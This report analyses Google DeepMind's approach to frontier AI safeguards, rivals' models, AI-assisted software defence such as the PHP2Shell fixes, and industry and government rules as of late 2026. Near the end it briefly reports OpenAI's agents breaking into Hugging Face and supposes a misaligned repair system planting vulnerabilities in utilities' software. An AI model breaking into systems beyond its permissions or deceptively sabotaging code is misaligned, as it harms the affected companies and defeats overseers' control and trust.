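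| | No comparable model is public | A rival's almost unprotected model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before Google's release | 1% | 9% |
| Risk if Google uses strong safeguards | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Risk if Google uses light safeguards | 5% | 9.6% |

If no comparable model is public, Google has to use strong safeguards, which add only 0.8 percentage points, because light ones would add four and exceed the limit. If the rival's model is already public, most attackers can get what they need from it, so Gemini adds only 0.6 points even with light safeguards. Google can then approve the release, even though the world is much more dangerous than in the first case.

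Strong safeguards prevent 3.2 percentage points more risk than light safeguards in the first case, but only half a point more in the second, because of the rival. This smaller benefit is also why Google no longer needs strong safeguards to pass its release rules.

Suppose that Google protects the weights only at Security Level 2, which is below its own recommendation. If rivals also protect similar models at Level 2, Google can judge its security adequate because it matches theirs. Google does not specify which rivals it would compare itself with. If the comparable model has open weights, those weights have no protection, so almost any security would exceed that standard. Google says its security may commonly be better than the levels it recommends, so this example shows what the rule permits and may not be what Google would do.

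### The case for counting rivals' models

Safeguards have drawbacks even when they prevent no harm. A model that refuses to explain how an attack works will also refuse some of the people who defend against attacks, and identity checks put off some legitimate users. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the safeguards burden Google's honest customers and make hardly anyone safer. Some of those customers may also move to a less careful company, which would then have more money to build its next model. Google says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

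The rule is also strictest when safeguards do the most good. The first developer to reach a dangerous level of capability cannot justify a release by citing a rival's model, so it has to reduce the risk itself. Its safeguards are most valuable then because attackers cannot get the capability elsewhere. Once rivals catch up, the rule loosens and the safeguards become less useful.

### How standards can fall together

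A developer calculating marginal risk treats its rivals' safeguards as fixed, although those rivals may be making the same calculation. Suppose that after Google's lightly protected release, four more developers each release a similar model that adds 0.6 percentage points of risk. The total risk reaches 12%, even though every release after the first rival's stayed within the one-point limit. If all six developers had used strong safeguards, each release would have added 0.8 points, and the total would have been 5.8%.

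Google's rule is less permissive than Moonshot's aim of not adding to the existing risk, because rivals' models are only one of several things Google considers. But the rule has no stated minimum for Google's safeguards.

Standards may also be slow to recover. If the careless rival later improved its safeguards, Google's lightly protected model might become the easiest for attackers to use. Google says it may update its assessment after a release in response to monitoring or incidents, but it does not mention a rival's improvement as a reason.

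Google also makes the comparison itself, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its rivals' safeguards are weak. Outsiders would have trouble checking its conclusion because companies keep many details of their security secret. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Despite these problems, Google should still consider other models, because a safeguard that takes a lot of effort and prevents nothing isn't worthwhile. But Google could set a minimum standard that applies whatever its rivals do, and announce when it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards to approve a release. Other developers could then see that safety standards had fallen, and governments would know where to intervene.

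### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI included a similar provision in its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

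Under its clause, OpenAI can lower its standard only as an exception that it has to announce, while Google's framework makes rivals' models a routine part of the assessment. Google does aim to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated material risk, but it might not think this applies to a release whose marginal risk it considers low.

In September 2023, Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

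Google's commitment was weaker to begin with. In version 2.0, Google said it might put a model's release or further development on hold if the available safeguards were not enough. It left that sentence out of versions 3.0 and 3.1, although both still require an internal review to find the risk acceptable before a public release.

### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google has nevertheless held back a model without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new model for coding, office work and cyber defence on 30 September 2026. According to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News), Google at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. Google also voluntarily offered the US government early access and planned to collect testers' feedback before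 a wider release.

The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use Argon.

This shows that Google will accept at least a short delay for safety, but it is weaker evidence of what Google would do without outside pressure. Anthropic had already restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in a similar way. In June, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its public models, and the government later set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Google announced Argon the day after its chief executive signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Google may have been following Anthropic's example, trying to avoid a similar suspension, or both.

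The delay was also short compared with the roughly two months by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models. In the earlier example of a developer with a six-month lead, holding the protected model back for 13 days would avoid only about 0.04 of the 18.6 units of risk. The delay probably helped more by giving testers time to report weaknesses in the safeguards, and security experts time to use Argon to find and fix flaws in important software before hackers had access to the model.

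The restriction does not show whether Google took rivals' models into account when it approved the wider release, or how long Google would wait if its safeguards were not ready and a rival was already selling a comparable model with few safeguards. Google would lose the most by waiting in that situation, and its framework would give it a reason to release its model anyway.

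## Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

A safeguard on Gemini does not stop an attacker who uses Kimi, but a power company that repairs the flaws in its software becomes harder to attack with any model. Shah and colleagues call this kind of protection societal readiness, and it is the part of Google DeepMind's plan that depends least on other AI developers.

In the earlier example with three equally capable models, attackers who chose the least protected one had a 20% chance of success until all three developers adopted safeguards. A defence that stopped half of all attacks would cut that to 10%, even if no developer had adopted safeguards.

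### Seven examples on one page

Shah and colleagues devote about one of their paper's 145 pages to societal readiness. They want severe harm to remain difficult to cause even with AI help, and they list seven ways AI could contribute to this goal. They do not say who would pay for these measures, which are most urgent or how much each would reduce the risk.

Three of the examples concern cyberattacks. Developers could help power utilities and other critical infrastructure companies patch vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. They could build hardened software, which gives attackers fewer flaws to find. They could also reduce false alarms in the systems that monitor networks for unusual activity. Suppose a network has a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, security staff have to search through about 1,000 false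 alarms to find the ten real ones. At 0.01%, they would have about 100 false alarms and a much better chance of stopping the attack in time.

The two biological examples could limit how far a pathogen spreads, though they would not stop anyone from releasing it. The first is earlier detection of outbreaks, for instance through EPIWATCH, an Australian system that scans news and other public sources for signs of disease. Laboratories could also sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for fragments that become more common at a roughly exponential rate. This method doesn't depend on recognising a known germ, so it might detect a new engineered pathogen. If infections double every three days, a warning two weeks earlier would come when about one twenty-fifth as many people are infected. The second is a system that lets people report infections in their community without giving up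 their privacy, and tells them their risk and what precautions to take.

The last two examples are tools against scams and misinformation. For scams, the paper mentions Google's SynthID, which puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. A scammer can avoid the watermark by using a model whose developer doesn't add one, so SynthID fits poorly here and has the same weakness as Google's other safeguards against misuse. For misinformation, the paper suggests "community notes for the entire internet". On the social network X, community notes are corrections that users write and rate, and a correction is just as useful whichever model produced the false claim.

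Filan suggested to Albanie that people in AI safety think too little about societal readiness. Albanie also used cybersecurity as his example, though he said he was not well qualified to judge how vulnerable infrastructure is overall. He agreed that using AI to develop vaccines or protection against chemical weapons would serve the same purpose. Filan asked whether releasing models helps by showing the public what AI can do. Albanie thought this was currently one of the most effective ways to increase readiness, but saw clear trade-offs. An obvious one is that a release also gives attackers the model, so a developer may help more by giving it to defenders first.

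### AI that finds and repairs software flaws

Google has since used AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and which is part of much of the world's infrastructure. In August 2025 it announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, had reported 20. That October, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that also writes repairs. Over the previous six months, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code, and researchers had reviewed each fix before submitting it. These numbers are small compared with the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities added to the main public register each year, but a single fix in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the new version.

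Other developers have similar programmes. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models the company otherwise restricts. One of those projects was PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Its maintainers also scanned their code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

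### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server. The flaws were more than a decade old, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the repair took so long. When a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later use it as if it were complete. A developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody had a concrete way to exploit it, and each possible repair risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. The security team decided by consensus and struggled to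 choose a repair, so the work repeatedly stalled.

AI-assisted research made the problem urgent. The security firm Calif began an audit through Patch the Planet on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run code on PHP servers. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, reported another method of attack on 24 August. Everyone at the PHP Foundation who worked on security made the fix their top priority, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The fix was released 71 days after Calif's report. In *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI credits frontier AI with finding the flaws before attackers did.

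The secret was kept for ten weeks and leaked in the last two days. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes the breach to someone who did not know about the restrictions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies circulated after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation said the video helped other people develop attacks. It also accused Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, of publishing it early and letting attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. The PHP developers brought their announcement forward by a day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

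Some attackers may have known even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Either someone had found the flaws independently or the news had spread before the PHP Foundation noticed.

The feared wave of attacks did not come. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counts 1,187 internet addresses that tried the attack in the first five days. By the weekend, about 130 new ones were appearing each day, and that number was steady. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports similar findings. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of attacks doesn't settle this, because people may have patched in time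 or the attack may have been too difficult. CrowdSec at least partly supports the second explanation, since it knew of no public exploit that worked reliably on a default PHP installation.

The search for flaws also created some of the danger. The problem was theoretical before August, and by October there was a working exploit and a video of it. Leaving the flaw alone would still have been risky, because other people with comparable models could probably have found it too. Calif and OpenAI found the same cause on the same day, though this is weaker evidence because Calif was working through OpenAI's own programme.

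### Getting fixes onto real systems

A fix protects only the servers whose owners install it. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, used old versions that the PHP project no longer fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

Owners who can't update immediately can use a filter to block attacks. CrowdSec had one blocking PHP2Shell requests almost four hours before the official fix came out, and it stopped attempts from 17 addresses before the flaws were officially public. But someone has to install the filter too, and the owner of a forgotten website may install neither the filter nor the update.

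In Hirshleifer's terms, writing a fix is a best-shot good, because one good repair works for everyone. Each installation of the fix does some good whatever other owners do, because someone who neglects a website mostly endangers that site and its users. Installation is therefore not usually a weakest-link good, where everyone's protection depends on the least careful owner. Shared infrastructure is more worrying, because a single careless power company could leave a whole region exposed. Fixing old, known flaws matters as well as fixing new ones, since the UK's NCSC found that attackers with AI agents were mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses.

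Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM 5.3 was able to attack Firefox. The first fix may not be enough. Four weeks after the emergency, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

All of this takes people's time. From July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also had to check over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated earlier ones or described something the team could not reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. An AI company that only finds flaws may therefore make the backlog worse, and might do more good by also paying for repairs. The PHP Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time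 without its funding.

### Early access for defenders

A developer with the best hacking model can let defenders use it before attackers have anything as good. Google did this when it limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted security experts for 13 days. The PHP flaw took 71 days to repair, so 13 days would have been far too short. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed model by 64 days at release, and even that would not have been quite enough. Website owners also had to install the fix once it was ready. This flaw was unusually hard to repair, and many others take only days, but a developer cannot know in advance which kind its model will find.

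To use its lead this way, a developer has to test how well its model can hack before releasing it. It then has to delay or restrict the release while defenders work, which means giving up sales to competitors. It must also protect the weights, since a thief could otherwise get the model at the same time as the defenders. Choosing which defenders get early access is also difficult. If the developer admits only large companies, it will miss projects such as PHP, where a small team maintains software that most of the web depends on.

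Wider access also makes secrets harder to keep. If 100 organisations know about an unpatched flaw and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The PHP developers had to tell software distributors about a fix in advance so that the distributors' users could update quickly, and the developers say one distributor published it early.

The value of early access also depends more on what rival developers do than the value of a finished patch does. If another developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, defenders lose their head start, even if they haven't finished patching.

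### Biological defences take longer

Vaccines take much longer than software patches. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. In December, a different vaccine became the first to be authorised based on a large trial, the fastest vaccine development in history. AI could speed up the design of a new vaccine, but that stage was already short. It would help less with testing the vaccine on thousands of people, building factories and giving billions of injections. Manufacturers must make and deliver every dose of a vaccine, while anyone can copy a software patch for almost nothing.

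Early warning is cheaper, but someone has to pay for wastewater sequencing every year, including the many years when it detects nothing. Health authorities must also trust the warning enough to act on it. An AI company could fund a detection network and supply the software, but it could not close schools or order people to isolate.

A lead of a few months could therefore give defenders time to repair many software flaws, but not to build a pandemic warning system from nothing. For biological weapons, a developer has more reason to keep its restrictions in place longer and to start supporting public defences well before its models become dangerous.

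### Misaligned systems and ordinary business decisions

Better-protected software would also make it harder for a misaligned AI system to break into other companies, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But it would not stop a system from abusing access that people had given it.

Using AI to make repairs could create a new danger. A misaligned system that repaired software for power utilities would have a good opportunity to plant a vulnerability, like the coding system in the paper's example of deceptive alignment. PHP's practice of having a person work on every patch gives some protection against this but slows repairs.

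These defences would do even less about gradual disempowerment, because an employer who replaces workers with AI is not attacking anyone.

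## Whether standards and laws supply the missing adoption

Stronger public defences make AI-assisted attacks less damaging, but they do not add safeguards to anyone's model. Shah and colleagues say that safeguards against misuse meaningfully reduce the risk only if all frontier developers adopt them, and in 2025 they hoped that shared standards would bring this about. By December 2026, companies and governments had produced several accords, plans and laws that might help. How much each one contributes depends on four things:

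- which developers it binds
- which of the paper's safeguards they must apply
- who checks that they do
- what happens with developers outside it

A standard or law that leaves out some developers can still help a lot against misalignment, but it helps much less against attackers who look for the least protected model.

The effect of a standard or law also depends on whether it requires developers to reach a given level of safety or only to publish what they do. Suppose a law makes every developer publish the share of misuse attempts that its safeguards block. If one company reports 99% and another reports 50%, both have complied. Customers and governments can then press the second company to improve, but attackers also learn that its safeguards are weaker. A legal minimum of 95% would force that company to improve its safeguards or withhold its model.

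### Industry bodies

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members develop best practices together, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This could help with the piecemeal harm that Albanie described, in which no single developer sees enough to recognise an attack. But the Forum doesn't solve the harder problem of getting developers to use good methods, because it does not require its members to use any particular safeguard and outsiders can ignore its advice.

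Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a standards body with a larger role. OpenAI confirmed the plan in mid-September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

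SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, which is close to what Shah and colleagues wanted. Li Jia reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

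The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA gets its power from US law, which requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas an AI company that disliked SAFA's standards could presumably leave and keep operating. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan's enforcement powers have not yet been spelled out.

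The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Li, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

Membership is also undecided. Li reports that SAFA's first round of assessments will probably not include Meta or many open-source developers, although its standards might cover their models later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source ones, who would have little say in the standards. Attackers can use the models of any developers SAFA leaves out, and to include those developers it will need either their consent or a law requiring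 them to take part.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang signed a different kind of safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump, who has adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, also signed it, as did the leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support.

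Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
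3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The first layer overlaps substantially with Google DeepMind's plan because it covers misuse and misalignment, both before and after release. The ban on unintended hacking addresses the kind of break-in that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had in 2026. But the four layers do not set a required level of security for model weights or a point at which a company must withhold a model.

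The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

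These are useful steps, and the companies can take them quickly. But each company sets its own minimum standards, so the standards may differ. In the earlier example, an auditor could truthfully report that the second company's safeguards block 50% of misuse attempts, as the company intended. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

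Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. Amazon has since released Ergo, one of the more capable American open-weight models. The accord has no provision for companies that stay out.

The accord will therefore probably do more against misalignment than against misuse, since hackers whom the signatories block can still download Kimi.

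### The Paris Call

Google did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France announced on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that did: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face. The US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China or Meta.

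The Élysée's official text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), agrees with Google DeepMind's paper on the basic problem, stating that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Companies also promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

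A common framework could eventually let companies test their models in the same way and compare the results, which the White House accord does not provide for. So far, signatories of the other agreement have only agreed to create such a framework. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, and none of the 14 companies that signed at least one is Chinese.

Chinese developers have joined such agreements before. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The second promise was stronger than a duty to publish, but each company would set its own thresholds. GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, has since produced working attacks on Firefox. Zhipu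 may consider that acceptable under its own thresholds, and no outside body can overrule it.

### California's SB 53

California has gone further by making companies' published promises legally enforceable. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

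A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and protects its weights. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

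These duties cover most of the topics in Google DeepMind's plan, but the law does not say how safe a model has to be. If Google relaxed its security to match its rivals', as its framework allows, it could still be complying with SB 53, because it would be following its published rules. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law makes it harder for a developer to break its commitments unnoticed, but it allows those commitments to be weak.

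*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, defends this design. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

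This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows which safeguards work best. But after a year, the checking was still the weaker half. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Under the definition of a reportable incident, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the model must generally have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore argue that it did not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

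Courts may do some of the checking instead. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI that relies on California's computer fraud law and concerns the Hugging Face attack. A large damages award could give every developer with assets in the United States a reason to contain its agents, regardless of which accords it had signed. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is severe.

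SB 53 also misses some developers. A young company with little revenue could train a model close to the frontier and avoid most of the law's duties. Another company could use distillation to reach similar capabilities with less computing power than the law's threshold. California would have trouble enforcing the law against a company in Beijing that had no staff or property in the state.

The law itself may not last. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House has proposed a national AI policy that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. Congress had not enacted it by July. Duball reports that in September Trump still opposed federal AI safety legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

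### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires more than publication. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models adequately against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risks.

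The European Commission's AI Office gained its main enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be about $10.5 billion, based on 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

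The Act does not define an acceptable risk in numbers. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework, set criteria for which risks they will accept, and report to the AI Office on each model. They must not go ahead with a model whose risks fail their own criteria. They also set a goal of protecting against insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a government, much like the security level Google now recommends for models with dangerous misuse capabilities.

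The company therefore writes the first version of its own standard, but a regulator can reject it. Of the arrangements in force by December 2026, this one comes closest to requiring a given level of safety. How strict it is will depend on the AI Office, which has had its full powers for only a few months.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

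The code also has a weakness similar to the one in Google's framework. Its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for any one model, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free download. But each new open-weight release reduces the number of closed models that companies have to protect.

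### China's proposed export controls

China could in principle regulate the developers that the American and European arrangements miss. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. The controls would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or an API. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

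China's commerce ministry said one aim of the licences is to prevent misuse. Officials could use them to stop a company from publishing the weights of an especially dangerous model, which no American or European body can do to a Chinese developer. That would help a great deal with the switching problem.

However, the proposal does not require refusal training, monitoring or any of the paper's other safeguards. A company would not need a licence to offer foreigners an unprotected model through an API. The easier treatment of open-source exports also suggests that China wants its companies to keep publishing weights. China's domestic safety rules require public chatbot services to pass a security assessment, but those rules deal largely with content. The export controls would therefore limit where some technology goes without making the models safer to use.

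### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Developers it binds | Safeguards it requires | Who checks | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None | None | Nobody | Can use or ignore its advice |
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided; probably not Meta or many open-source developers at first | Outside tests and incident reports, under standards still to come | Certified auditors | No stated power over them |
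| White House accord | Six US companies, by promise | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, at no common level | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | No provision |
| Paris Call | Ten companies, by promise | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | No regulator | No provision |
| SB 53 | Developers above a computing threshold, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | A published framework that the developer must follow, and incident reports | California's attorney general and emergency office | Hard to reach if they are abroad |
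| EU AI Act and code | Any developer with a very powerful model on the EU market | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The EU's AI Office | The EU can restrict their models, but not recall downloads |
| China's export controls (proposed) | Companies exporting listed technologies from China | None of the paper's safeguards | China's commerce ministry | No effect |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in most of these arrangements, so the developers with the most commitments are largely those that already publish safety frameworks. The arrangements may make these companies more reliable, but they do much less to add companies without comparable safeguards, which is what the paper's condition requires.

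### Open weights and other countries

If every developer in the United States and Europe adopted strong safeguards but no Chinese developer did, the Western developers together would be in the same position on misuse as the single leading developer in the earlier example. With a three-month lead, their safeguards would cut the total risk over two years by about 11%, compared with 90% if every developer adopted them.

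Bringing China in would therefore be very valuable, but it is unlikely. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had rejected the idea, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping.

Even a global agreement would have to deal with open weights separately, because no law can make Moonshot monitor copies it has already given away. A law could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights and forbid publication if the model was too dangerous. None of the arrangements in the table sets a danger limit for publication in advance, although the EU's AI Office could try to impose one on a particular model.

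Governments could also regulate the companies that run the models, as Microsoft proposes in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026). Microsoft wants risk-based "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks use, at several points in the AI industry. Cloud companies would identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power or get access to especially risky capabilities, and would watch for signs of serious misuse. Since most people would have to rent computers to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, such a rule could restore some of the lost monitoring.

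The rule would not restore all of it. Well-funded attackers can buy their own hardware, others could rent it in a country without such a rule, and smaller models will probably match today's Kimi before long. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers could rent elsewhere, and wants countries to agree on a common minimum so that attackers cannot choose the country with the weakest checks. Otherwise, the weakest-link problem would move from AI developers to cloud companies.

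Calls for binding or global rules have become common, even from AI companies. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, and the next day Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, as Stan reports. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices, and that the United States is especially well placed to shape global rules because no company can match its classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, and wants governments to limit AI systems that do AI research without meaningful human oversight. Mandatory testing could establish a common level of safety. So far these are only proposals, and the US government, which has authority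 over most of the leading developers, prefers voluntary commitments.

### What Google has supported

Google DeepMind has supported common rules in principle since the day it published its AGI safety plan, when Dragan and colleagues called a coordinated international approach "critical". Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, made a more specific proposal on 14 July 2026 for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, as an alternative to a new federal agency. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the SAFA plan to this proposal.

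A body with FINRA's legal powers could secure much of the adoption that the paper's approach needs in the United States, because developers could not simply opt out. The version that Google is now planning with OpenAI and Anthropic lacks those powers, which would have bound companies like Meta. Google is not solely to blame, since the government-backed version stalled in Washington.

Google's absence from the Paris Call is harder to reconcile with its support for international coordination. The practical loss is small, because Google has already promised outside audits under the White House accord and would help set incident-reporting rules through SAFA. For the same reason, signing would have added little burden. With Google's signature, all three companies behind SAFA would have signed the same international text, making it more awkward for other developers not to sign.

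Google's record on specific American bills has done less to promote the adoption its researchers want. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to have their compliance audited. The governor vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, kept the requirement to publish a framework but dropped the requirement to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while trade groups that include Google opposed it.

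SB 1047 was a rare attempt to make developers meet a safety standard. Critics reasonably feared that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, and that this would discourage open research. But a company that objected to the bill's details could have proposed another way to make developers meet a standard.

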